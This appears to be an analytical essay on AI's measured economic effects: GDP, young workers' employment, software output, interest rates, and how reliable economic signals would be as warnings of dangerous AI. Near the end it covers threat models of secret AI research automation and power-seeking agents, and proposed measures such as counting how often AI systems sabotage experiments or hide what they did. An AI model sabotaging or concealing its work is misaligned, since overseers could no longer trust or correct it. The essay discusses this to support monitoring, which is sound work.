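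*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US GDP growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. This misreads the estimate, because GDP subtracts imports only to cancel purchases already counted in investment. If companies had bought none of this equipment, investment and imports would both have been lower, and growth would have been about the same.

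The servers themselves therefore added little to growth, but the AI boom raised it in other ways. Econbrowser's calculation doesn't separate out data-centre buildings and power stations, which American workers do build. Baker also thinks richer households are spending some of their stock market gains. Consumer spending rose at a rate of 3.8 percent in the first estimate, while total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen only 0.6 percent over the previous year.

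The boom also takes resources from other industries. Baker reports that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in some areas can't find construction workers. After falling for decades, computer prices rose at a rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter.

Growth from using AI should appear in output per hour of work, which rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew by an average of about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022 in the figures Erdil and Barnett use, and Baker notes that it grew considerably faster during the technology boom of the 1990s.

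That figure is consistent with a modest effect from AI but hard to reconcile with a large one. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel expected 0.7. Productivity growth often changes from one year to the next by more than the gap between these estimates, for reasons unrelated to AI, so a single year can't show which was closer.

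### Young workers

If AI is replacing people, the effect might appear in particular jobs before it appears in national output. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

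They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and about 4 percent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

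The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Young people's employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would hardly affect total employment. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the more exposed occupations. By June 2026 that number had fallen to about 51. If it had grown at the same rate as the other occupations, it would have reached 63. The difference is 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1 percent of all jobs.

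*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) found a similar pattern in government records that link American workers to their employers. The paper compared industries within each state. In the industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, again mainly because employers hired less.

A larger estimate covers workers of all ages. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report a calculation by two research groups that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019.

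This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. There would be no shortfall if the expected growth rate of white-collar employment after 2019 were only about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect on unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had finished a bachelor's degree and left education. The unemployment rate in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They also compared these graduates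 with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

The graduates' unemployment rate didn't jump in the summer of 2026, and it didn't rise significantly compared with either of the other groups. Official figures leave out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently. Including them added almost two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

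### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a restaurant job isn't counted in programming employment, but isn't unemployed either. Between November 2022 and June 2026, for every 100 young workers at the ADP firms, exposed occupations lost about six jobs and other occupations gained about four. An unemployment survey could easily miss such a change.

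The studies also use different starting points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure change since late 2022, and most of the gap they found had opened by the summer of 2025. Fairlie and Wu's comparison years already include much of the decline, so their method is better at detecting a sudden deterioration in 2026 than a slow one that began earlier. The household survey also reaches few people in any narrow group. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the results were too noisy to be much use.

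ADP's customers are not typical employers, so the payroll data include too many large firms and too many jobs exposed to AI. In a much larger Census Bureau survey, employment of young people from 2022 to 2024 grew only about 2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the true difference could have been zero. The ADP data show a 13-point gap for the same period. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, but they differ widely on education, health and public administration. The effect is therefore more believable for office work in private firms than for the economy as a whole.

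Even where the gap is real, AI may not be the cause. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 points. It isn't clear which figure is better. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

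The economist David Deming blames remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He points out that firms began hiring fewer junior staff about six months before ChatGPT's release. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and whether an occupation can be done from home. In the ADP data, however, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points.

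Deming is right that occupations exposed to AI were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in them had risen relative to less exposed occupations, so some relative decline was likely anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that since mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed. The first 13 or so, lost by late 2022, reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came later, so a return to normal can't explain them.

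Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not responsible, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. But graduates who can't find office work compete with non-graduates for other jobs, so AI could have contributed to the rise in both groups.

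AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well. None of these studies suggests that it has replaced enough workers to change national output.

### More code, but few more products

Programmers adopted AI earlier and more thoroughly than almost anyone else, so their work may preview what happens elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them than before.

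The doubling may overstate the gain, because developers who have to produce twice as many changes can divide the same work into smaller ones. Even if every change was as valuable as before, someone still has to decide what to build, review the proposed code, integrate it with everything else and persuade people to use the finished product.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their research in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

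The task models predict this when one task becomes much easier and the others don't. Suppose developers really did write 2.8 times as much code, and releases rose 30 percent as a result. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the production function from the second section gives that result if writing code made up 36 percent of the cost of a release before the change. At σ = 0.3, the share would have to be 50 percent, and both shares are believable.

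If those shares are right, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 56 percent at σ = 0.5 and 35 percent at σ = 0.3. Writing code faster would already have delivered most of its possible gain, so any further large gain would have to come from automating the rest of the work. The calculation is rough, since 180 percent is the highest estimate and developers may have used some of the extra code to improve each release.

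The weak response of downloads suggests a different limit, which is the time people have to try new software. A program that nobody installs adds very little to the economy, however cheap it was to make.

### Why hasn't output risen more?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of AI's effects depends on how quickly people and organisations change. The timing supports this view, because agents that can finish a useful share of ordinary freelance projects have existed for only months. The latest productivity figures end in September, before Anthropic released the model that scored 41.3 percent. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, so it would be surprising if firms had already reorganised around agents.

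If slow reorganisation is the main reason the economy lags behind AI capabilities, productivity should keep improving for years even if AI stops getting better. Firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of competitors that use the same models. A long delay would also make dangerous general agents more likely to arrive before broad automation.

But slow reorganisation is a poor explanation of what happened to programmers. They changed how they worked, and code output rose sharply, yet releases rose much less. That fits better with the idea that AI still cannot do some essential tasks. According to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), people may remain necessary in a job even after AI can do many of its tasks, because customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold responsible, or the work may require physical presence and judgment.

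On this account, making AI better at tasks it can already do will add little to output. Output should rise quickly once AI can do the tasks holding output back, and until then employers should compete for people who can do those tasks. The evidence for such competition is mixed. Among workers in their forties, employment has grown somewhat faster in occupations where people use AI mainly to assist their work. A shortage of essential workers should also raise pay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

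Some limits on AI would delay both broad automation and dangerous agents, while others would mainly delay automation. An AI that loses track of long, open-ended projects would have as much trouble seizing power as running a company. If AI mainly lacks a physical body or customers' trust, that would slow its effect on the economy but do little to stop it from hacking.

The gap might also be smaller than it looks, because tests can exaggerate what AI can do in practice. AI performs best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. For example, the research agents did all the engineering for their two papers, but both were rejected.

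The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss because it uses real projects and human judges. But each project comes with complete instructions, and the agent never has to find out that the client wanted something else. A real client would also have to work out which two fifths of the agent's work was good enough, and judging an architectural drawing might take an expert.

If tests overstate what AI can do, scores will keep rising while customers notice much less improvement. Agents will do worse on new, private tasks than on published ones, and firms that cut junior hiring because of AI will start hiring juniors again. Dangerous abilities might then be further away than test results imply, although the agents in security tests did break into companies' real networks.

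All three explanations are probably partly true. For the economy as a whole, the short time since agents became useful may explain most of the gap. In software, where people have used AI for longer, missing tasks seem to matter more.

New companies have no old habits to change, so they could help to separate the explanations. If firms founded around AI produce far more per worker than established competitors using the same models, slow reorganisation is the main obstacle. If they run into the same limits, the problem is with AI itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention early evidence that such startups have smaller, more technical and more senior staffs, so they seem able to manage with fewer people but still look for experienced ones.

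## How reliable would economic warning signs be?

AI's effect on the American economy is still small, which might reassure people who expect a boom before any catastrophe. How much it should reassure them depends on how different the statistics would look if danger were close. An economic warning sign is a change in output, productivity, jobs, prices or investment that is meant to show danger approaching in time to act. Danger could arrive without the sign (a miss), or the sign could appear and no danger follow (a false alarm).

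### Misses and false alarms

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a dangerous system will appear within two years, and watches for unusually fast economic growth as a warning. Of 200 possible futures, 100 would then be dangerous and 100 safe. Suppose also that fast growth gives a timely warning in 40 of the dangerous futures and a false alarm in 10 of the safe ones. The other 150 futures look ordinary, but 60 of them are dangerous, so two years without fast growth would lower the chance of danger only from 50 to 40 percent.

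In general, the chance of danger when the sign is absent is

*D* × *M* / (*D* × *M* + (1 − *D*) × (1 − *F*)),

where *D* is the chance of danger beforehand, *M* is the share of dangerous cases that the sign misses, and *F* is the share of safe cases with a false alarm.

| Dangerous cases in which the sign appears in time | Chance of danger if it appears | Chance of danger if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
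| 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 88% | 25% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a sign that misses most dangers can still be a good reason for alarm when it appears, though its absence is a poor reason to relax. If a precaution costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent. That precaution would still be worth taking if the sign in the first row were absent, but not if the sign in the last row were.

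Watching several signs is more useful than watching one only if they fail to appear for different reasons. If two independent signs each appear in 40 percent of dangerous cases, the absence of both lowers the chance of danger to 31 percent. If both depend on the same thing, such as a company selling its best model, they may always appear or fail together. The absence of both would then leave the chance of danger at 40 percent, the same as the absence of one.

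A warning sign must also appear early enough for governments to act on it. If a government needs a year to respond, a sign that appears six months before the danger is effectively a miss.

### Comparing the signs

Nobody can calculate from past cases how often economic warning signs fail to appear before an AI catastrophe, because there has not yet been one. We can still compare the signs by how early each would appear and what else could cause it.

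| Sign | How early it might appear | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates | Years ahead, if investors foresee the change | Wars, tariffs, government deficits, inflation |
| Investment | Often a year or more ahead, since data centres take time to build | Optimism, tax rules, the cost of borrowing |
| AI company revenue | As soon as customers pay | Price changes, competition, decisions to keep a model private |
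| Hiring | Within months of firms changing their plans | Interest rates, remote work, the end of a hiring boom |
| Unemployment | Later than hiring, and later still if people take worse jobs | Recessions, people giving up the search for work |
| Wages | Late, and possibly in the wrong direction at first | Labour shortages, inflation |
| Productivity | After firms have reorganised | The business cycle, revisions |
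| GDP | After wide adoption | Trade, public spending, population, revisions |

Anyone who wants to run millions of agents has to invest in chips, but investment reflects what companies hope for. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from the spending of large technology firms that these firms expect high growth, though with a great deal of uncertainty. The investment boom is also already under way, as it would be in many safe futures as well as dangerous ones, so only a further change in its size would be informative.

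AI revenue has a similar weakness. Anthropic's revenue rose tenfold in a year. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, finds it plausible that AI companies will keep growing extremely fast while the economy goes through something like the dot-com boom. Revenue can also fail to reflect a danger, because a company that stops selling its best model and uses it for research instead will earn less from it just as the model becomes more important.

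Wages are the most misleading of the eight, because pay can keep rising until machines are about to take over a worker's last task.

### Why GDP can miss a large change

GDP values everything at its price, so a service that becomes very cheap counts for little however much people use it. Suppose AI services make up 5 percent of spending and their output doubles every year while everything else stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, each doubling cuts their price relative to other goods by three quarters, so relative spending on them halves.

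American statisticians measure each year's growth by averaging growth calculated at old prices and at new prices. By that method, AI services would raise output by 3.1 percent in the first year, 1.6 percent in the second, 0.8 percent in the third and 0.4 percent in the fourth. After four years there would be sixteen times as many AI services, but measured output would be 6 percent higher. Using the first year's prices throughout would give a rise of 75 percent.

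The lower GDP figure is reasonable, because GDP is meant to reflect what people will pay for, and people who already have plenty of AI services gain little from more. But it is nearly useless to someone watching for danger, who wants to know what the systems can do. Measuring GDP at old prices would be no better, because it would have given false alarms throughout the past fifty years as computing got cheaper.

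Data revisions also make economic warning signs less reliable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's second estimate of economic growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 0.9 percentage points higher, at an annual rate, than its first. That revision is larger than the 0.7 points a year that Aghion and Bunel expected AI to add to productivity growth.

Some uses of AI barely show up in GDP. If a free chatbot replaces a $100 visit to an accountant, GDP falls. When an AI company has its own model do research, statisticians record at most what the work cost. If $10,000 of computing replaces $1 million of researchers' time, measured research spending falls even though the company does as much research as before.

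### The argument from interest rates

Interest rates could in principle give the earliest warning, because long-term lenders have to consider what will happen decades ahead. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to become rich or die soon have little or no reason to save, which leaves less money to lend and raises the rates borrowers have to pay.

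The standard formula is

*r* = ρ + γ × *g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate and γ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. The remaining term, ρ, measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. In an essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1. Growth of 2 percent then gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

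In one study of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. The evidence on how the risk of death affects saving comes from individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Share prices are a worse guide than real interest rates, because the prospect of extinction would lower them while the prospect of rapid growth could move them either way.

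The American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, which Chow and colleagues took as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. By March 2026 it had risen to 2.75 percent. Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range. He thinks the rate is evidence against only the most extreme near-term forecasts. He also thinks an expected growth rate of 5 percent would be hard to detect.

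A small probability of upheaval raises interest rates less than one might expect. Suppose an investor thinks there is a chance *p* that money will become worthless before a bond matures in *T* years, because everyone will be either dead or extremely rich. The investor would need about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* in extra interest a year to make up for that chance, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Chance that money becomes worthless before the bond matures | Extra yearly interest, 10-year bond | Extra yearly interest, 30-year bond |
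|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A 50 percent chance of upheaval within ten years would be obvious in 10-year interest rates, but the effect of a 10 percent chance would be easy to confuse with that of ordinary events. If AI had caused the whole rise in the 30-year rate since 2022, the formula would imply a 29 percent chance of upheaval within thirty years.

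AI probably didn't cause the whole rise in real yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows them jumping after the "Liberation Day" tariff announcements and again after the war with Iran began. Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026) lists AI companies' demand for capital as one cause, along with government deficits and less worry about inflation.

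The natural rate, which is the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used daily data to look for the cause. Over the three-day windows around major AI releases, the natural rate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. Budget news explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and US Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest of the rise a puzzle.

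*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) finds the same pattern around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

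Faster growth could also lower bond yields. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that it makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than public spending does. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, and higher bond prices mean lower yields.

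The economist Caleb Maresca has published models that make opposite predictions about interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the households that are wealthiest when AI arrives get control of most of its labour, and competition to be among them raises interest rates beforehand. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.

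A warning sign that could either rise or fall can't have a low miss rate. Even a clear rise would be ambiguous, because extinction and limitless wealth have identical effects on bond prices in the standard model, as the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) shows.

Well-informed investors might not move interest rates much. Someone who is sure that money will soon be worthless gains nothing from a bet that pays out afterwards. The bet is profitable only if enough other people come to share that view before then, so rates may follow the opinions of millions of ordinary savers more closely than those of the few people who know most about AI. But a professional investor who expected savers to start worrying in time could still profit by acting before them, so this objection weakens the case for using interest rates as a warning sign but doesn't defeat it.

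### Three routes to danger

How well economic warning signs work depends on how the danger arrives. Tools might spread widely first, with general agents coming years later. General agents might instead spread through the economy almost at once. Or a few companies might automate AI research internally and have very powerful systems before anyone else has used them.

| Sign | Tools spread first | General agents spread at once | Research automated inside a few firms |
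|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and productivity | Rise over several years | Rise steeply, perhaps too late | Hardly change |
| Hiring and unemployment | Hiring falls in one occupation after another | Both worsen within months | Change only at AI companies, if at all |
| Wages | Rise in some jobs and fall in others | May rise briefly, then fall | Hardly change |
| AI company revenue | Grows steadily | Jumps | May slow if firms keep their best models |
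| Investment | Rises with demand | Rises beforehand if companies foresee demand | Rises, unless better software is enough |
| Long-term interest rates | Uncertain direction | Uncertain direction | No reaction until investors find out |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast GDP growth would give a timely warning in 95 percent of cases on the first route, 30 percent on the second and 5 percent on the third. The second figure is low because adoption can be sudden once agents are reliable enough. If the routes are equally likely, growth gives a timely warning in 43 percent of dangerous cases, close to the 40 percent in the first example.

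If growth then stays ordinary for two years, the first route, which would have given people the longest time to prepare, accounts for only 3 percent of the remaining danger. The second accounts for 41 percent and the third for 56 percent.

Someone who gave the first route a 90 percent chance, and the others 5 percent each, would expect the sign to appear in 87 percent of dangerous cases. The same two ordinary years would then lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 50 to 12 percent. Ordinary growth is therefore very reassuring to people who already expect broad automation to come first, but not to those who expect secret research to. GDP data can't settle which group is right while growth remains ordinary, because even over many decades an economy on its way to full automation can look like one that will stop just short of it.

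### Measures from inside AI companies

On the third route, the clearest evidence would be inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for. They warned that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the companies.

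Workshop participants compared tests of AI with data on how companies use it. Tests can give early warning because AI has an ability before anyone relies on it, but test tasks are tidier than real work. Company data describe real work but arrive later, and companies may not want to share them. Toner and colleagues rank research skills in levels, from engineering through experiments and new ideas to overall strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so they suggest watching how quickly AI advances through the lower ones.

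Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures. Several would record things that no economic statistic covers:

- how researchers divide their time between doing research and checking AI's work
- how far AI influences major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run
- how many defects AI-generated work contains, depending on how closely people reviewed it
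- how often AI systems sabotage experiments or hide what they have done
- which actions AI may take without human approval

None of the proposed measures is reliable alone. The recorded number of sabotage attempts will be too low if AI systems hide them well. The number of researchers could stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. The share of research spending that goes to computing could rise just because chips became more expensive.

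Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. It would be worrying if AI were making more of the important decisions while its work contained more defects, even if either change alone had an innocent explanation. Some of the most revealing figures are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Toner and colleagues found that new transparency rules in the European Union and California covered little of this information. They also warn that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally.

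Better data may not settle the argument. CSET's main finding on this point is that both those who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau can explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect an explosion can blame poor software that somebody will soon fix, rather than a basic limit on the model's intelligence. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect a plateau can conclude that the easy tasks are running out, rather than that progress is accelerating.

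Evidence favours one view over another only if that view makes the evidence more likely. Suppose the first group gives a 70 percent chance that some weakness will last another year, and the second gives 80 percent. If it does last, someone who was evenly divided between the two views should favour the second by only 53 to 47. METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates how hard it is to get decisive evidence, since its estimates of the speed-up varied widely even with internal data.

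It would help if both sides said in advance which results would change their minds. Toner and colleagues suggest testing how easily skill in AI research carries over to other fields, for example by measuring how many examples a system needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If it needs a lot of new data for each job, large effects elsewhere will lag behind automated research, which could give governments time to respond.

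### Would anyone act?

A warning is useful only if people respond to it. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, expects that mass unemployment would bring public unrest, political movements and cheques mailed to people. Chan and colleagues think that faster AI progress could spur reform. The economists' statement of July 2026 suggests that people sometimes raise the alarm without waiting for growth figures.

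But the response to economic warning signs might address the wrong problem. Payments to people who have lost their jobs would relieve hardship without making any AI system safer. Chan and colleagues also worry that rapid change could push governments into hasty decisions, such as AI restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

Fast growth might provoke even less caution than unemployment, because voters and governments like it. Kung and Paron point out that American tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. A government with a similar windfall from AI would have a strong reason to keep the boom going, especially if it feared falling behind a rival.

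People could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand how they will respond to a particular sign. Several AI companies already promise stronger safety and security measures once their models can automate enough AI research, and Toner and colleagues recommend emergency plans for a sudden jump in capabilities. Such commitments are easier to make before large profits depend on breaking them. Someone must still judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and METR was already unsure about Anthropic's July models.
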